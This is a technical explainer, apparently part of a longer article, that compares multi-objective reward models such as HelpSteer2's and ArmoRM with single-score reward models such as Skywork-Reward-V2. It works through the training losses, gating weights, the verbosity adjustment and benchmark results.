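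The same paper suggests collecting comparisons between responses to different prompts, which would give the prompts a common zero point. Sun and colleagues show that these comparisons should also contain fewer labelling errors, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their model, raters choose correctly about 67% of the time when the responses to a prompt vary little in quality, and about 84% of the time when the variance is ten times as large. The model assumes that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the gap in quality, but people may well find it harder to compare a sonnet with tax advice than to compare two sonnets, which would reduce the gain in accuracy.

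### From ratings to predicted scores

A regression reward model starts with a language model whose usual output layer, the one that predicts the next word, has been removed. The prompt and response go in together. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the reward model uses the hidden state of the last token, which can draw on everything before it. A linear layer then computes one score for each objective by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient and adding up the results:

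predicted score for objective j = wⱼ · h

Here *h* is the hidden state and *wⱼ* is the list of coefficients for objective *j*. HelpSteer2's reward models have five such outputs and ArmoRM has 19. Training minimises the squared error, added up over the objectives and averaged over the training set:

loss = average of Σⱼ (predicted scoreⱼ − ratingⱼ)²

For the sentence about the pop song, with invented predictions, the calculation looks like this:

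| Objective | Rating | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 3.4 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Complexity | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Verbosity | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The total is 0.50, and half of it comes from verbosity, so this example would affect the verbosity score most. The calculation uses only one response.

HelpSteer2 argues that a model trained to predict verbosity separately can learn to tell length from quality. This is possible if training adjusts the whole network, because all five outputs share one hidden state, which the verbosity ratings help to shape. But if the helpfulness ratings themselves favour length, the loss does not require the model to separate the two.

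To build ArmoRM, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues froze the network of an earlier reward model, which a team including several of them had trained on preference pairs, and fitted only a linear layer on top. This took so little compute that it could run on an ordinary processor with a standard statistics library. Because the ratings can't change the shared network, fitting the 19 outputs together gives the same result as fitting 19 separate regressions, and the verbosity ratings have no effect on the helpfulness score. Each objective can use only what the network had already learned from people's overall preferences, so if the network kept little information about honesty, the linear layer can't recover it.

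### Merging datasets

Few datasets rate everything a developer wants, so developers combine several. HelpSteer's creators merged theirs with Open Assistant by converting the older ratings to a scale of 0 to 4 and training one model with nine outputs. ArmoRM's team combined eight datasets and put every rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

new rating = (old rating − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

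A HelpSteer rating of 3 out of 4 and a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 both become 0.75 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Responses with the same score may still differ in quality, because different raters scored them under different instructions.

Most ratings in the merged data are missing. A HelpSteer response has five of the 19, and a BeaverTails response has only its safety label. The ArmoRM team leave the gaps empty and calculate the loss only on the ratings that exist:

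loss for one response = Σⱼ mⱼ (predicted scoreⱼ − ratingⱼ)²

where *mⱼ* is 1 if the response has a rating for objective *j* and 0 if it doesn't. This lets every dataset contribute without anyone having to invent ratings. The amount of evidence behind each score varies a great deal as a result. UltraFeedback supplies about 240,000 examples for honesty, HelpSteer about 35,000 for verbosity and BeaverTails about 30,000 for safety.

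After training, ArmoRM outputs all 19 scores for every response, even for qualities that were never rated on similar responses. Honesty ratings and safety labels come from different datasets, so the training data doesn't show how the two are related within a single response. When ArmoRM scores the honesty of an answer about weapons, it extrapolates from the honesty ratings in UltraFeedback.

### What an average leaves out

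The mean rating minimizes the average squared error, so a model trained this way predicts a score that doesn't show whether raters disagreed. If half the raters give a response 1 and the other half give it 3, the model should predict 2, even though nobody gave that rating. It should also predict 2 for a response that everyone rated 2.

Disagreement of this size is common. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Xiangyang Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2-Disagreements, which has several people's ratings for each response. The helpfulness ratings differed by 2 points or more for 43.49% of responses, and 24.34% had both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost the same, although correctness seems more factual. These shares may overstate the disagreement in HelpSteer2's final training data, which excludes the most disputed responses.

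As an alternative, the paper replaces the linear layer with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a reward vector remains. Running it 32 times on one response gives 32 reward vectors, whose spread is meant to reflect how much raters would disagree. On helpfulness, these spreads were closer to people's ratings than a single predicted number was, with an average distance of 0.80 compared with 1.03.

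Clusters in the model's helpfulness scores are far from exactly matched to disagreement among raters. The scores formed separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses that had both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. The spread of the scores still helps identify judgments that are likely to be wrong. On one test of helpfulness, excluding the 30% of pairs with the least certain scores raised the model's accuracy on the rest from 80.8% to 88.1%.

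## The case for named objectives with learned weights

A reward vector can't rank responses until each objective has a weight. If one answer is more correct and another more coherent, the weights determine which ranks higher. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, make the fullest case for naming the objectives and learning the weights from preference data. They argue that people can then check whether a reward model's decision process roughly matches their own.

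### Fixed weights

The simplest method is to use the same weights for every prompt. Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did this with the scores from their HelpSteer2 reward model:

overall score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They picked these weights because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts. Complexity and verbosity have no weight, so a short answer is neither rewarded nor penalized for its length. The full-sentence answer about the pop song, rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for both correctness and coherence, scores 6.95. The answer "No" is rated 4 for helpfulness, and if it also gets 4s for correctness and coherence, it scores 7.60, the maximum.

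The weights are easy to misread, because an objective's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings in HelpSteer2 gives a rough measure of influence:

| Objective | Weight | Standard deviation of ratings | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
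| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Correctness has about three and a half times the influence of coherence, though its weight is less than twice as large, because nearly every response is coherent. The weights also don't show that correctness matters more than helpfulness. The two ratings are so closely correlated that moving weight from one to the other would change few rankings.

The team also used this sum to train policies. In one experiment, a policy wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and the team kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each as a preference pair for further training. In another, they used the sum as the reward in reinforcement learning. Neither policy became wordier on MT Bench, where their answers averaged 1,492 and 1,497 characters, compared with 1,514 for the starting model. Their MT Bench scores rose from 7.96 to 8.09 and 8.13. These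 results are encouraging for a sum that gives length no weight, but the team didn't train a comparison policy on a single-score reward model, so they can't attribute the results to splitting the reward into separate objectives. The reinforcement learning run was also short, at 64 steps, and the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The team suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

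Developers still use fixed weights. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add up scores for accuracy, similarity to a reference answer, format and step-by-step reasoning, subtract a penalty for repetition, and tune the five weights by trial. With their fullest version, a very small model reached 29.9% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 19.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, scores rose in some categories and fell in others, so the evidence for their design is weak outside mathematics.

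### The objection to fixed weights

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues consider fixed weights too rigid. When a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, they want safety to have a large weight, so that unsafe responses rank below safe ones. When a prompt asks for help with a math problem, safety is less relevant and the objectives related to helpfulness should take priority.

A large safety weight can do harm on a mathematics problem because the safety scores are estimates. If two equally safe answers received equal safety scores, their safety terms would cancel when one overall score was subtracted from the other, and the weight would have no effect. But ArmoRM learned safety from BeaverTails, so its estimates for two algebra answers may differ by accident. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. An accidental gap of 0.08 in safety then contributes 0.064 to the difference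 between the overall scores, while a real gap of 0.30 in helpfulness contributes only 0.060, so the less helpful answer can get the higher overall score.

A lower safety weight would fix the algebra case but might let a detailed answer to a dangerous request score higher than a refusal. A single set of weights may work for two objectives and two kinds of prompt, but it gets harder to find as the number of each grows. ArmoRM has nineteen objectives. Choosing their weights by hand for every kind of request would be impractical, so ArmoRM uses a trained network to compute them.

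### How ArmoRM computes an overall score

ArmoRM scores a response in five steps:

1. The backbone, a frozen Llama-3 language model with 8 billion parameters, reads the prompt and then the response.
2. A linear layer turns the hidden state at the end of the response into nineteen scores, one for each objective.
3. The gating network turns the hidden state at the end of the prompt into nineteen weights.
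4. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from every score.
5. It multiplies each adjusted score by its weight and adds up the results.

ArmoRM's download page compares five of the model's nineteen scores with human ratings on an example from HelpSteer's validation data, about synonyms of "beautiful". On HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, ArmoRM predicts 2.8 for helpfulness (the rater gave 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). All five predictions are too low, but the objectives are in nearly the right order.

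The gating network is small, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It produces one number *z* for each objective, and a formula known as softmax converts these numbers into weights:

weight for objective i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₉))

Exponentials are always positive, so no weight can be negative, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. As a result, if everything else stays the same, a higher honesty score can never lower a response's overall score, whatever the prompt. The same is true of every other objective except verbosity, because of the adjustment in step 4. A regression with unrestricted weights might well give honesty a negative weight if that fit the training data.

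The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. A response therefore can't raise its score by shifting the weights towards the objectives it does best on. Calculating the weights also takes almost no extra compute, because the backbone has to process the prompt anyway.

A drawback of changing the weights with each prompt is that the overall score loses the single scale across prompts that regression reward models are meant to provide. An overall score of 0.7 on a coding question reflects a different weighting of the objectives from a 0.7 on a medical question. The nineteen separate scores still have fixed scales.

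### The verbosity adjustment

The HelpSteer2 team could simply leave verbosity out of their sum. ArmoRM's team couldn't, because most of their other scores rose with verbosity, and an average with no negative weights would favour long responses too. Their correction replaces each score *rᵢ* with

adjusted rᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

where *λᵢ* sets how much to take off for objective *i*. They chose each *λᵢ* so that, across the responses in UltraFeedback, the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity.

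With the most familiar kind of correlation, Pearson's, the right value follows in two lines. The correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and

covariance(rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity, r_verbosity) = covariance(rᵢ, r_verbosity) − λᵢ × variance(r_verbosity)

so λᵢ = covariance(rᵢ, r_verbosity) / variance(r_verbosity). This is the slope of the line that best predicts the objective's score from verbosity. If helpfulness scores rise by 0.2 on average whenever verbosity rises by 1, then *λ* is 0.2, and the adjustment takes away the rise that verbosity alone would predict. Haoxiang Wang's team used Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the scores instead of their sizes. It has no such simple formula, but the idea is the same.

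For verbosity itself, only *λ* = 1 will do, and that turns the adjusted verbosity score into zero for every response.

### A worked example

In an invented example with three objectives instead of nineteen, the gating network assigns weights of 0.6 to helpfulness, 0.3 to honesty and 0.1 to verbosity for a given prompt. Response A is short, and response B is long and slightly more helpful. The two are equally honest.

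| Objective | Weight | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Adjusted A | Adjusted B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall score** | | | **0.750** | **0.814** | **0.675** | **0.639** |

B wins by 0.064 without the adjustment, but A wins by 0.036 with it. For example, A's adjusted helpfulness is 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74.

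The adjusted scores make it hard to see what verbosity is doing, because a little of it has gone into every row. Collecting all the verbosity terms in one place gives its effective weight:

0.1 − (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15

The overall score is therefore 0.6 × helpfulness + 0.3 × honesty − 0.15 × verbosity, using the original scores. Each objective's contribution to B's lead is its weight times the gap between B's score and A's:

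| Objective | B's lead, unadjusted | B's lead, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +0.024 | +0.024 |
| Honesty | 0 | 0 |
| Verbosity | +0.040 | −0.060 |
| **Total** | **+0.064** | **−0.036** |

The table shows why A won. B gained 0.024 for being more helpful but lost 0.060 for being longer. The trade-off is also explicit. B is 0.40 more verbose, so it would have needed to be 0.10 more helpful to make up for it, since 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.6 × 0.10. A developer who thinks that is too harsh can dispute a specific number. With an ordinary reward model, the developer would see only the scores, 0.675 and 0.639.

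With no adjustment and a verbosity weight of zero, B would still win, by 0.744 to 0.720. Whether B should win depends on why its helpfulness score is higher. If length swayed the raters, the adjustment corrects their mistake. If the extra length contains something useful, the adjustment penalizes B for it. The correlation is the same in both cases, so the method can't distinguish between them.

### When the adjustment doesn't carry over

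A *λ* that removes the correlation on UltraFeedback need not remove it anywhere else, because the link between length and quality varies between datasets, as it did between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. Zhilin Wang and colleagues also publish the standard deviations needed to turn those correlations into the Pearson version of *λ* for helpfulness:

λ = correlation × (standard deviation of helpfulness / standard deviation of verbosity)

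| Dataset | Correlation | Standard deviation of helpfulness | Standard deviation of verbosity | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.256 | 0.979 | 0.929 | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.060 | 1.270 | 0.757 | 0.10 |

A developer who set *λ* on HelpSteer and used it on HelpSteer2 would subtract more than twice the amount needed for the newer data. The adjusted helpfulness score would then correlate at about −0.10 with verbosity, turning a mild preference for long responses into one for short responses. These figures come from human ratings. ArmoRM carries the same risk, though its numbers would differ because it adjusts predicted scores and uses Spearman correlation.

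UltraFeedback is an awkward reference in one respect, because it has no verbosity ratings. The ArmoRM team had to rely on the verbosity scores that their model predicted for UltraFeedback's responses, and the model had learned verbosity from HelpSteer's responses, which are shorter and more businesslike.

Even on UltraFeedback, the zero correlation applies to the dataset as a whole, so long answers could still have an advantage on requests for essays and a disadvantage on yes-or-no questions, with the two cancelling out. The gating network can do little about this. It can shift weight between objectives with larger and smaller values of *λ*, but verbosity's effective weight stays negative as long as those values are positive. When a user asks for a long, detailed guide, the reward still counts length against the answer, and the answer's scores on helpfulness and the other objectives have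 to make up the difference.

A weighted sum also handles verbosity poorly. People often want a moderate amount, but a positive weight always rewards more and a negative weight always rewards less. A policy trained to match requested ratings can instead be given a target in the middle of the scale. Zhilin Wang's team trained policies this way and, with HelpSteer2's longer responses, got better results by requesting a 2 on verbosity and complexity than by keeping their earlier default of 4.

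### Training the gating network

The last part of ArmoRM to be trained is the gating network, which learns from preference pairs. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues froze both the backbone and the linear layer, so that only the gating network could change, and used the Bradley–Terry loss with one addition:

P(chosen response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of chosen − score of rejected)))

The multiplier *β* is needed because the overall scores lie close together. In the worked example, A leads by 0.036, which gives a 51% chance that a rater prefers A without *β* and a 97% chance with *β* at its starting value of 100. Training adjusts *β* together with the gating network.

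The roughly one million preference pairs come from ten datasets covering general conversation, safety, code and step-by-step mathematics. When raters preferred a response that scored higher on honesty, the gating network can lower the loss by giving honesty more weight on similar prompts. This training stage took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card.

Freezing the scores is a clever choice because training on preferences can then change how much honesty counts, but not what the honesty score responds to. Training everything together on preference pairs could have made the score labelled "honesty" track whatever best predicted people's choices, such as length. In ArmoRM, the score's meaning depends only on the honesty ratings and what the backbone had already learned. A developer with new preference data can also save compute by retraining only the gating network and leaving the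 nineteen scores unchanged.

The weights have no such protection, because the gating network learns them only by predicting raters' choices. If the code-complexity score happens to correlate with something people like in lists of synonyms, the network will learn to use it, which may be why code complexity has the largest weight in the synonyms example. The weights in that example are also hard to interpret because even the largest is only about a fifth of the total. Most of the result comes from many small contributions, and an explanation with nineteen parts is much harder to take in than the three-row table above.

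### Results on RewardBench

The ArmoRM team tested their model on RewardBench in 2024. RewardBench's overall score is a weighted average of four main categories and a fifth set of older tests, which counts half as much as each of the others.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, trained on HelpSteer2 | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |
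| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| Llama-3 8B that compares two responses directly | 85.7 | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| The Bradley–Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |

This was an excellent result for supporters of named objectives. ArmoRM beat its own backbone by 5.4 points and came within 0.3 points of an NVIDIA model more than forty times its size. The NVIDIA model also predicts named scores, so the two best reward models in the comparison both used named objectives. Interpretability didn't seem to reduce accuracy here, though people had reason to expect it would. Later models have overtaken both, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

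The gap between the top two models depends on which tests are averaged. Zhilin Wang and colleagues leave out the older tests. Their models do poorly on those tests, probably because competing models had trained on data from the same sources. In their average, NVIDIA's model leads 92.0 to 90.8.

### What the comparison with fixed weights shows

The row for fixed weights reports the paper's one ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes. The team kept the nineteen scores and the verbosity adjustment but learned a single set of weights for all prompts. This version scored 84.9, only 1.3 points above the backbone. Letting the weights vary with the prompt added another 4.1 points.

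Named scores with one set of weights weren't enough. They did slightly worse than the backbone alone on Chat Hard, which contains difficult comparisons between similar responses. Varying the weights raised the Chat Hard score by 14.5 points and Reasoning by 4.8. Safety rose by only 2.0, although the team had used safety as its example of why weights should vary. One likely reason is that a fixed safety weight already works when the two responses differ clearly in safety and does little harm when they don't. Chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

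The comparison supports weights that depend on the prompt, but it is weaker evidence on whether the objectives need names. A gating network that can choose among nineteen scores for each prompt has much more freedom than a single set of weights, and it might have done just as well with nineteen unnamed scores. Testing this would require training a version with the same structure but no ratings for the separate objectives. The comparison with the backbone is also confounded, because ArmoRM was trained further on eight sets of ratings and ten sets of preference pairs.

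The published experiments leave several other parts of the argument untested:

- The team didn't compare ArmoRM with and without the verbosity adjustment, so its effect on accuracy and on length bias is unknown.
- They didn't remove individual objectives to see which of the nineteen mattered.
- They didn't change any weights by hand, although the ability to do so is half of their case. Other researchers have since tried it.
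- They didn't train a policy on ArmoRM's scores, so the paper has no direct evidence on reward hacking, which it gives as a reason for wanting interpretable rewards.

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model size on one English-language benchmark. They also warn that an interpretable reward model may be easier for malicious users to exploit because its weaknesses are visible.

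### Choosing a few objectives for each prompt

Later work makes some of the missing comparisons. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Its reward model, VL-MDR, has 21 named objectives, including object counting, object location, geometry and harmful content, but uses only a few of them for any one prompt.

The training data consist of about 321,000 preference pairs. Three large judge models picked the three most relevant objectives for each image and question and compared the two responses on those objectives and overall. The team kept a pair only if the judges agreed with one another and with the pair's original label, which removed about 22% of the initial pairs.

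VL-MDR has three small networks on top of a 7-billion-parameter backbone. The first reads the question and estimates how relevant each objective is, and VL-MDR keeps the *k* most relevant. The second scores the response. The third reads the question and sets the weights, using softmax over the selected objectives only:

weight for objective i = mᵢ exp(uᵢ) / (m₁ exp(u₁) + … + m₂₁ exp(u₂₁))

Here *uᵢ* is the third network's output for objective *i*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if VL-MDR selected the objective and 0 if it didn't. With *k* at 3, VL-MDR might select counting, location and the attributes of single objects for a question about how many red cars stand to the left of a bus. The other eighteen objectives get a weight of exactly zero. ArmoRM's softmax can make a weight small but never zero, so every objective affects the score on every prompt. VL-MDR's explanations are therefore shorter, and an irrelevant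 objective can affect its score only if the first network selects it by mistake.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with three objectives and declined as they added more. They conclude that a moderate number gives enough information without adding noise from irrelevant criteria. They may be right, but their judges had marked exactly three objectives for every training example, so the model would probably do best with three whatever the ideal number was. The result is therefore better evidence for selecting objectives than for using exactly three.

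The most useful experiment trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs and tested them on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that judge answers about images:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One score | 64.55 |
| 7 broad objectives, with labels for each score | 67.12 |
| 21 scores, without labels for each score | 68.72 |
| 21 objectives with labels, no selection by prompt | 69.77 |
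| Full VL-MDR | 70.81 |

Splitting the reward into separate scores raised accuracy by 6.3 points. About two-thirds of that gain, 4.2 points, came from using 21 scores without labels for which response was better on each objective. Adding those labels, which tie each score to its name, raised accuracy by another 2.1 points, so interpretability came with a modest gain in this experiment. However, 21 scores without labels were more accurate than seven with them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many scores and a way to choose among them, which may also explain ArmoRM's result.

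Selection by prompt added only 1.0 point here, while ArmoRM gained 4.1 from varying its weights. The backbone may explain the difference. VL-MDR trained most of its backbone along with the scores, so the scores could adapt to different kinds of question. ArmoRM's scores were fixed in advance, so only its gating network could adapt.

The full VL-MDR did well against other reward models, but not decisively. It scored 73.06 on VL-RewardBench, compared with 72.98 for Skywork-VL-Reward, a model of similar size that gives a single score. The gap was wider, 71.84 to 68.82, when each category counted equally. Chen and colleagues also used each model's scores to pick preference pairs for training a separate policy, and the two policies performed almost equally well on four tests.

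VL-MDR did badly on the safety part of another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, where it was right 51.2% of the time, little better than guessing between two answers. Skywork-VL-Reward scored 62.0%, and the best single-purpose reward model in the comparison scored 92.9%. VL-MDR has objectives for harmful content, bias and privacy, and about a tenth of its training labels concern them, but those scores would have been a poor way to catch unsafe answers.

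## The case for a single overall score

Skywork-VL-Reward gives only one score per answer, yet it nearly matched VL-MDR overall and did better on safety. Developers need only one number to rank responses, so results like these may well make them question whether to split the reward at all.

### Reasons to predict one number

People judge a response as a whole. Most readers can tell which of two condolence letters is better before they can say why. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence for this. The HelpSteer2 raters scored two responses and also said which one they preferred. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, the raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Differences in correctness or coherence may explain some of these preferences, and a five-point scale is coarse. Still, when people compare responses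 directly, they make distinctions that their helpfulness ratings don't capture.

A fixed list of objectives also leaves some qualities out. In one example from the guidelines, two answers about photosynthesis are both correct, and one is preferred for its style, formatting and a few extra facts. None of HelpSteer's five objectives is called formatting, but an overall judgment includes it automatically.

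The list may omit less than this example suggests. The raters wrote reasons for their preferences, and a language model sorted the reasons by topic. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of them, correctness in 61.4%, and stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour in only 5.9%. However, the raters had just filled in the five ratings and had been instructed to concentrate on substance.

Predicting the parts also takes up training effort. In the earlier pop song example, verbosity accounted for half of the squared error, so much of the training on that example would go toward predicting verbosity. A developer who wants only an overall score could have spent the same training on predicting helpfulness.

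### NVIDIA's matched comparison

The NVIDIA team mainly wanted to compare regression with Bradley–Terry training, but two of their models test splitting directly. Both started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained on the same prompts and responses from HelpSteer2. One learned to predict all five ratings and the other only helpfulness. The table gives their RewardBench scores, along with those of three models that used the raters' preferences:

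| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preference pairs only | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness rating, then preference pairs | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

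Splitting the score into five ratings lowered the overall RewardBench result by 0.6 points, or about 18 of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks if every task counts equally. The five-rating model did better on Chat Hard, the category the team considers closest to what a model learns from their data. Neither difference is well established, because only one run per model is reported.

The five-rating model lost even though its weights were chosen to maximize its score on RewardBench itself. The team tried values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each objective and kept the best combination. A full search covers about four million combinations, including one that gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else 0. The model's helpfulness score therefore can't have done better than 92.4 by itself, so poor weights don't explain the gap. Unless the difference is luck, learning to predict the other four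 ratings seems to have made the helpfulness score slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a developer learns more about a response from five scores than from one. They still find the single rating easier to work with, because it avoids conflicts between objectives and doesn't require a weighted sum.

Their best recipe trains on helpfulness ratings first and on preference pairs afterwards. The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry penalty multiplied by the strength of the preference:

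penalty = −m × log P(chosen response preferred)

Here *m* is 1 if raters found the chosen response slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. The same ranking error is therefore penalized three times as heavily on an easy pair as on a close one. This second stage raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7. The team then extended the stage's change to the network's parameters by about half, which gave 94.1, the highest score among more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

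The gap between 94.1 and 92.4 overstates how much splitting the score lowers performance, because the team didn't report giving the five-rating model the same second stage. Only the 0.6-point comparison is matched.

In another of the team's experiments, training on raters' reasons as well as their verdicts did not help. The models read two responses and wrote out which was better. One that learned to write only the verdict scored 90.0, while one that also learned to write the reasons scored 88.1. However, the reasons were free-form text on only about 6,600 tasks, and the team warn that more structured reasons might give a different result.

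### Why ArmoRM's gain doesn't settle the matter

ArmoRM's 5.4-point lead over its own backbone doesn't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's result, because ArmoRM also had further training on about 585,000 rated examples and then on preference pairs. Training on preference pairs targets the same ranking task that RewardBench measures, and in NVIDIA's experiment it improved a model that had only one score throughout. Isolating the effect of splitting the score would require training the backbone's single output on the same additional data as ArmoRM.

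Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two designs. Their network has one output that learns from preference pairs and several that learn from ratings, and all of them share a hidden state. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, they report these RewardBench scores:

| Training data | Single score, trained alone | Single score, trained jointly | Several scores, trained alone | Several scores, trained jointly |
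|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

The models with several scores did far worse when trained alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of good ratings, which cost more to collect than preferences. The way they combine the scores may also matter. Their joint model takes a plain average, and if the separately trained model does too, it gives verbosity as much weight as correctness.

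Joint training improved the single score by 6.8 and 4.6 points, so a network can learn to predict several ratings without losing accuracy on the overall score. But the joint model had extra ratings to train on, and NVIDIA's two-stage recipe suggests that helpfulness ratings alone might have provided much of the gain.

### Newer benchmarks

RewardBench no longer separates good reward models well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that models scoring over 90 on it didn't reliably do better elsewhere than models scoring about 80. The paper tested ArmoRM and other models on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style, and RewardBench 2, where most tasks require the model to pick the one right response out of four.

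| Reward model | Base model | Scores per response | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | 19 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 64.8 | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3 8B | 1 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest version | Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 |

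Even a single-score model with less than a tenth of ArmoRM's parameters now has a higher average score. But ArmoRM dates from June 2024, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models came out a year later, built on newer base models and trained on far more data.

OffsetBias is a fairer comparison, because it appeared within weeks of ArmoRM and has a base model of the same family and size. The two score almost the same on average. ArmoRM leads on RewardBench 2, while OffsetBias leads on RM-Bench, perhaps because OffsetBias was trained on data meant to counter biases such as a preference for length.

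The choice of base model alone can change a score by more than the gap between most of these designs. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained single-score reward models on the same preference data from different starting points. The model built on the plain version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on their benchmark, while the one built on the version already trained to follow instructions scored 72.8. That 7.9-point difference is larger than ArmoRM's 5.3-point deficit against Skywork-Reward v0.2.

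Two other models on the same benchmark, URM and QRM, allow a closer test. Each adds separate attribute scores to a Skywork reward model, much as ArmoRM does with its own backbone. URM scored 73.9 against 73.1 for the Skywork model of its size, and QRM scored 76.7 against 75.8. Both models also had further training, so these small gains, like ArmoRM's, can't be credited to the attribute scores alone. Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from altered designs in the 27-billion-parameter family that includes QRM. Skywork's own v0.2 model beat the variants with altered losses on average across their benchmarks, although they don't extend the claim beyond that family.

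### What the leading models have in common

Liu and colleagues credit the success of Skywork-Reward-V2 to its data. They trained it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million. For a smaller group of pairs, a language model first listed the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for each comparison. Human raters checked these notes and used them to choose the better response, with a search engine for factual questions. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human choices as examples, and the resulting reward models helped filter the rest.

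Named qualities influenced the most successful single-score model because they guided the people who labelled the pairs. The reward model itself learned only from which response those people preferred in each pair.

In Malik and colleagues' results, the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Llama 3.1 8B came first with 84.1. Two LMUnit judge models, each about nine times its size, came next with 82.1 and 80.5. Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict have also done well. The largest model in *Think Twice* (2025), with 14 billion parameters, scored 85.9 on RM-Bench and beat every single-score model in that paper's comparison, which didn't include Skywork-Reward-V2.

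The evidence for 2026 is less certain. Wizwand's *reward modeling*, a web page that collects published results, lists a Skywork-Reward-V2 model first on RewardBench, RM-Bench and two other benchmarks, with 96.0 on RM-Bench. A rubric-based system, OpenRS, leads on JudgeBench, which uses difficult pairs of answers where one is better. The page is incomplete, since it lists 90.3 as the best score for the Focus category of RewardBench 2, although Malik and colleagues had already reported 98.4 for Skywork-Reward-V2. In these results, single-score models still lead on most tests. Systems that use rubrics or written reasoning are close competitors, and no model with a fixed list of named objectives leads.

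### The reply from supporters of named objectives

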